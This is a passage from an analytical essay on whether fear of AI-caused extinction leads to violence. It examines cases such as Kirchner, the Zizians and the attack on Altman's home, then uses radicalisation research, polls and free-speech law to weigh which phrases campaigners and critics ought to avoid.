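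The account comes from people who had just fallen out with Kirchner, and it reports their fear that he might attack someone, not an attempted attack. In April 2026, Mowshowitz mentioned an earlier scare, apparently this one, and wrote that luckily nobody had been hurt.

Kirchner already believed that AI might cause extinction while he campaigned for Stop AI, which was then committed to nonviolence. If he did abandon nonviolence, that belief alone can't explain why he did so when he did. The members who reported him also believed in the danger, so a critic who counts Kirchner as evidence that the belief leads to violence should take them into account too.

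### The Zizians

The case of the Zizians is the deadliest and the hardest to interpret. They are a small group around Ziz LaSota, who came out of the Rationalist community, an online movement interested in philosophy and technology whose members often worry about AI. Tech Policy Press calls the group "cult-like", links it to six deaths, and says that LaSota gradually came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it.

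But the six people who died were a landlord who had been in a dispute with his tenants over unpaid rent, the parents of one of LaSota's associates, a US Border Patrol agent, and two people connected with the group. None of them was an AI developer, and someone who wanted to stop superintelligence would have had no obvious reason to kill them.

The group also had militant views about eating animals and unusual ideas about never giving in to threats. These views might explain a fight with a landlord or a border agent better than fear of AI does. Prosecutors have charged several people over some of the deaths, but a conviction that establishes who killed someone doesn't necessarily establish the motive. The Zizians are evidence that a few people who worried about AI became violent, but much weaker evidence that worrying about AI made them violent.

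### Incidents with other motives

Two days after the attack on Altman's home, police arrested two people over a gunshot nearby and booked them for negligent discharge of a firearm. OpenAI said the incident had no connection with Altman, although the first reports had called it a second attack on him. Unless evidence of such a motive emerges, it shouldn't be counted as violence by people who fear extinction.

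People also dislike AI companies because they fear losing their jobs or don't want a data centre near their homes. Mowshowitz predicts that over several years most violence connected with worries about AI will have nothing to do with extinction. His prediction is convenient for people who share his fears, and nobody can check it yet, but it is a good reason to find out what an attacker believed before blaming a forecast of extinction.

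Some of the threats come from the other side. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, said that an investor had called for violence against him. If threats counted against the opinions of the people who make them, they would count against opinions on both sides of the AI debate.

### Extreme opinions and violent acts

In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe radicalisation with two pyramids, replacing their earlier single pyramid, which had many sympathisers at the bottom and a few terrorists at the top. The opinion pyramid runs from people who don't care about the cause, at the base, through those who sympathise with it and those who think violence for it is justified, to those who feel a personal moral obligation to commit violence. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing,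 through legal activists and illegal protesters, to terrorists.

McCauley and Moskalenko separated radical opinion from radical action because one often occurs without the other. They estimate that about 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. Many people also join in violence without having radical ideas. Some follow a friend or a brother, some want revenge for a personal injury, and some want excitement or status.

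A high extinction estimate doesn't put someone on the upper levels of the opinion pyramid. Yudkowsky cares a great deal about stopping AI but rejects private violence, so he is far from the top. If only about one in 100 people with radical opinions acts on them, the proportion among people who merely expect a catastrophe should be much smaller.

In an earlier paper about terrorists who act alone, McCauley and Moskalenko suggested two profiles. Some are isolated people with a grievance and a psychological disorder. Others feel the suffering of strangers intensely and think they have a personal duty to stop it. As Ward describes him, Moreno-Gama resembles the first profile, and in his own document he at least claims the motive of the second.

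Researchers don't have to choose between mental illness and belief as the explanation for an attack, though lawyers may have to argue for one. In *A False Dichotomy?* (2015), Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 terrorists who acted alone with a sample of terrorist group members. About a third of the lone attackers had a history of mental illness, compared with about 3% of the group members. One likely reason is that terrorist groups turn away recruits who seem unreliable. Most of the lone attackers had no such history, and the vast majority of people with a mental illness never attack anyone, so a diagnosis is about as poor a predictor of violence as an opinion is.

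### What polls can tell us

Many people tell pollsters that killing an executive can be acceptable, for reasons that almost certainly have little to do with superintelligence. In December 2024, after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, an Emerson College poll found that about 17% of American voters, and 41% of those under 30, considered the killer's actions acceptable.

These figures probably exaggerate how many people approve of murder. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that surveys had overstated American support for political violence, partly because the questions were vague and partly because some people clicked answers without reading them. If 6% of respondents choose at random between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", they add 3 percentage points to "acceptable".

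But even if only one in 10 of the approving young voters meant it, that would still be about 4% of young voters, or well over a million people if young Americans in general felt the same way. Almost none of them have attacked an executive. Polls like this are a reason to worry that an attacker may find a sympathetic audience afterward, but they are very poor predictors of who will commit an attack.

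### Why a few cases can't give a rate

To find out how often high estimates lead to violence, researchers would need to know how many people hold them. Suppose one person with a high estimate has attacked an AI executive because of it. The rate would be one in 10,000 if 10,000 people hold such estimates, but one in 10 million if 10 million do. The number of people depends on whether "high" means 10% or 90%, and on whether someone who ticks a box in a survey counts as believing it.

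A single attack is also weak evidence of how many to expect. By the usual statistical standard, it is compatible with an average of about 0.025 to 5.6 attacks over the same period. Including Kirchner and the Zizians would raise the count, but that requires assuming what Kirchner intended and why the Zizians' victims died, both of which are disputed.

Even an exact rate wouldn't show that the belief caused the violence. Showing that would require comparing people who hold the belief with similar people who don't. A troubled young man might have fixated on a politician or an insurance company instead if he had never heard of superintelligence. If so, the belief affected whom he attacked but not whether he attacked anyone. Warnings about AI would then have put Altman in serious danger without necessarily increasing the total amount of violence.

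The small number of attacks so far doesn't prove that future violence is unlikely either. Far more people heard about AI extinction in 2026 than in 2022, and many of them have had little contact with the people who have spent years arguing against violence. If AI becomes more frightening, or the political response more disappointing, the past rate of attacks may be a poor guide to the future rate.

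### Expecting the end of the world

In July 2026 Jordyn Abrams argued in Tech Policy Press that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk, and so become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She compared fears about AI with the beliefs of the Islamic State, which used a vision of the end times to justify its brutality, and of white supremacists who attack infrastructure to hasten society's collapse.

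She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, and almost all of them obey the law. The poll supports her claim that apocalyptic belief is common, but it also implies that such belief rarely leads to violence.

What people expect to follow the disaster, and what they think they can do about it, probably matters more. The white supremacists want the existing order to collapse because they hope to replace it. People who fear extinction from AI want to prevent it, and they need governments and international agreements to survive so that they can. An attack that weakens those institutions serves the aims of the white supremacists but not of people who fear extinction. Someone who fears extinction might still believe, as Moreno-Gama apparently did, that violence would prevent it, so the difference is only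 partly reassuring.

In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), the historian of religion Catherine Wessinger studied groups that expected a catastrophe. Most such groups wait peacefully. She found that violence tended to involve groups that outsiders had attacked, groups whose plans were failing, and groups that had set out to overthrow the existing order.

The comparison is loose, because campaigners against AI don't live in communes or follow a prophet. But if it holds at all, hopelessness may be more dangerous than a high estimate. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of extinction, and that a treaty could prevent it, can campaign for the treaty. He has fewer reasons to stay peaceful if he has heard that politics is useless and that the public regards people like him as lunatics.

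### Responsibility for frightening words

After the attack, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He was referring to a long, critical magazine article about him, which someone had told him was making things more dangerous for him. He later said he regretted his choice of words. Others blamed warnings about extinction. The policy analyst Shoshana Weissmann wrote that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to such attacks, and added, "It has to stop".

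Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks without sounding apocalyptic, and she notes that they have often spread apocalyptic stories themselves. She quotes Altman's Senate testimony that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Hardly anyone would accept that Altman is partly to blame for the attack on his own home, but that follows if everyone who helped spread the fear shares responsibility for the firebomb.

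Her advice is also hard to follow when the speaker thinks the facts are frightening. A geologist who expects a volcano to destroy a town can avoid lurid descriptions of the lava, but she can't make "most of you will die if you stay" reassuring. Abrams writes that Moreno-Gama's mindset "led him to attack", but doesn't mention the defence's claim that he was ill, which had been public since April.

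Yudkowsky thinks it would be silly for everyone to die because nobody dared to talk about the danger, or to defend a high estimate of it, and so nobody tried to prevent it. If a warning were acceptable only when no unstable person could react badly to it, nobody could warn the public about a pandemic or a corrupt government either. People have attacked doctors and officials over many kinds of true statements.

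American law protects almost all of this speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. An extinction estimate falls far short of that standard, but it can still be wrong to say something the law allows.

Some critics use the term "stochastic terrorism" for speech that makes an attack more likely, though nobody can predict which listener will carry it out. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz quotes a writer who calls the concept unfalsifiable and says that both American parties use it to blame each other's speech for crimes. The writer has a point, because after almost any attack, someone can find a speech that resembles the attacker's opinions. Still, if a speaker told a million people every day that a named man was about to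 murder their children, we would expect the man to be in more danger.

### Which phrases should people avoid?

Mowshowitz asks people who worry about AI to stop using certain phrases, even if they believe them. He asks them not to call AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and especially not "mass murderers" or "child murderers". He also asks them not to respond to an attack by asking what the companies expected, saying that the companies brought it on themselves, or calling violence the inevitable result of failing to stop the companies.

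He defends other alarming statements if the speaker believes them, including extinction estimates, the claim that creating minds more powerful than ours threatens humanity's existence, and the claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. That last claim is about cause and effect, while calling anyone who tries to build superintelligence a mass murderer adds an accusation.

The argument from self-defence helps explain the distinction. Most people think they may use force against a murderer, so an accusation of murder identifies someone who seems to them a permissible target, which a forecast doesn't do. Someone who hears that Altman is about to murder their children already has several of the premises needed to justify attacking him, and may supply the missing ones without noticing.

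A reader objected that Mowshowitz can't separate cause and effect from blame so neatly, and used the same drunk-driver comparison as the anonymous poster in 2023. The reader asked why people shouldn't say that AI developers are to blame if they can foresee that their work may kill everyone.

People can condemn AI developers without calling them murderers. They can say, "What these companies are doing is reckless and should be illegal," which blames the developers and proposes changing the law. "Murderer" is less accurate, since the developers don't intend anyone to die, and it suggests a different remedy. Campaigners therefore lose very little by following Mowshowitz's advice, at least for the words on his list.

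Nobody has shown that avoiding these phrases would prevent an attack. A person having a psychotic episode might react as badly to a calm estimate of 90% as to an insult. But avoiding the phrases takes little effort, so it would be worthwhile even if it reduced the danger only slightly.

The press can also add to the danger. Mowshowitz was appalled that The San Francisco Standard published Altman's address in an article about people attacking his home. A published address helps a would-be attacker more directly than an extinction estimate does, and other readers learn almost nothing useful from it.

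### Telling people that they ought to be violent

If words can push people towards violence, then the claim that anyone who sincerely fears extinction would be violent could do so too. People who make this claim usually want to discredit the fear, but a listener who already fears extinction may take it as a reason for violence. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz told people who condemn violence while predicting the death of everyone's children to "Have the courage of your convictions" or shut up.

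In McCauley and Moskalenko's terms, a forecast gives people something to fear, whereas someone who makes this taunt is telling them they have a personal obligation to commit violence. Belief in such an obligation is the top level of the opinion pyramid. The taunt is also an attack on their pride. Another person Mowshowitz quotes, describing only their own preferences, would rather look like a dangerous radical than "a feckless and insincere grifter". Being called insincere gives someone like that an incentive to do something dangerous.

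Moreno-Gama's wish to show that he was "fully sincere" sounds very much like an answer to such a charge, but nothing in the complaint suggests that he had read the taunts. He wrote that he had to lead by example because he was advocating killing, so he may instead have been worried about asking others to take a risk that he wouldn't take himself. Blaming the taunts for the attack would repeat the mistake of people who blame PauseAI because he posted on its server.

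A philosopher who asks whether a belief implies support for violence gives readers a chance to find the false premise, which they don't get when someone states only the conclusion by daring a particular campaigner to bomb a data centre. Even if the speaker expects the campaigner to ignore the dare, thousands of strangers may read it, and the speaker knows nothing about them.

Critics who think AI poses no danger can argue that superintelligence is far off or will be easy to control. If they are right, frightened people will have less to fear. Telling those people that sincerity requires violence leaves them just as frightened and makes staying peaceful look like cowardice.
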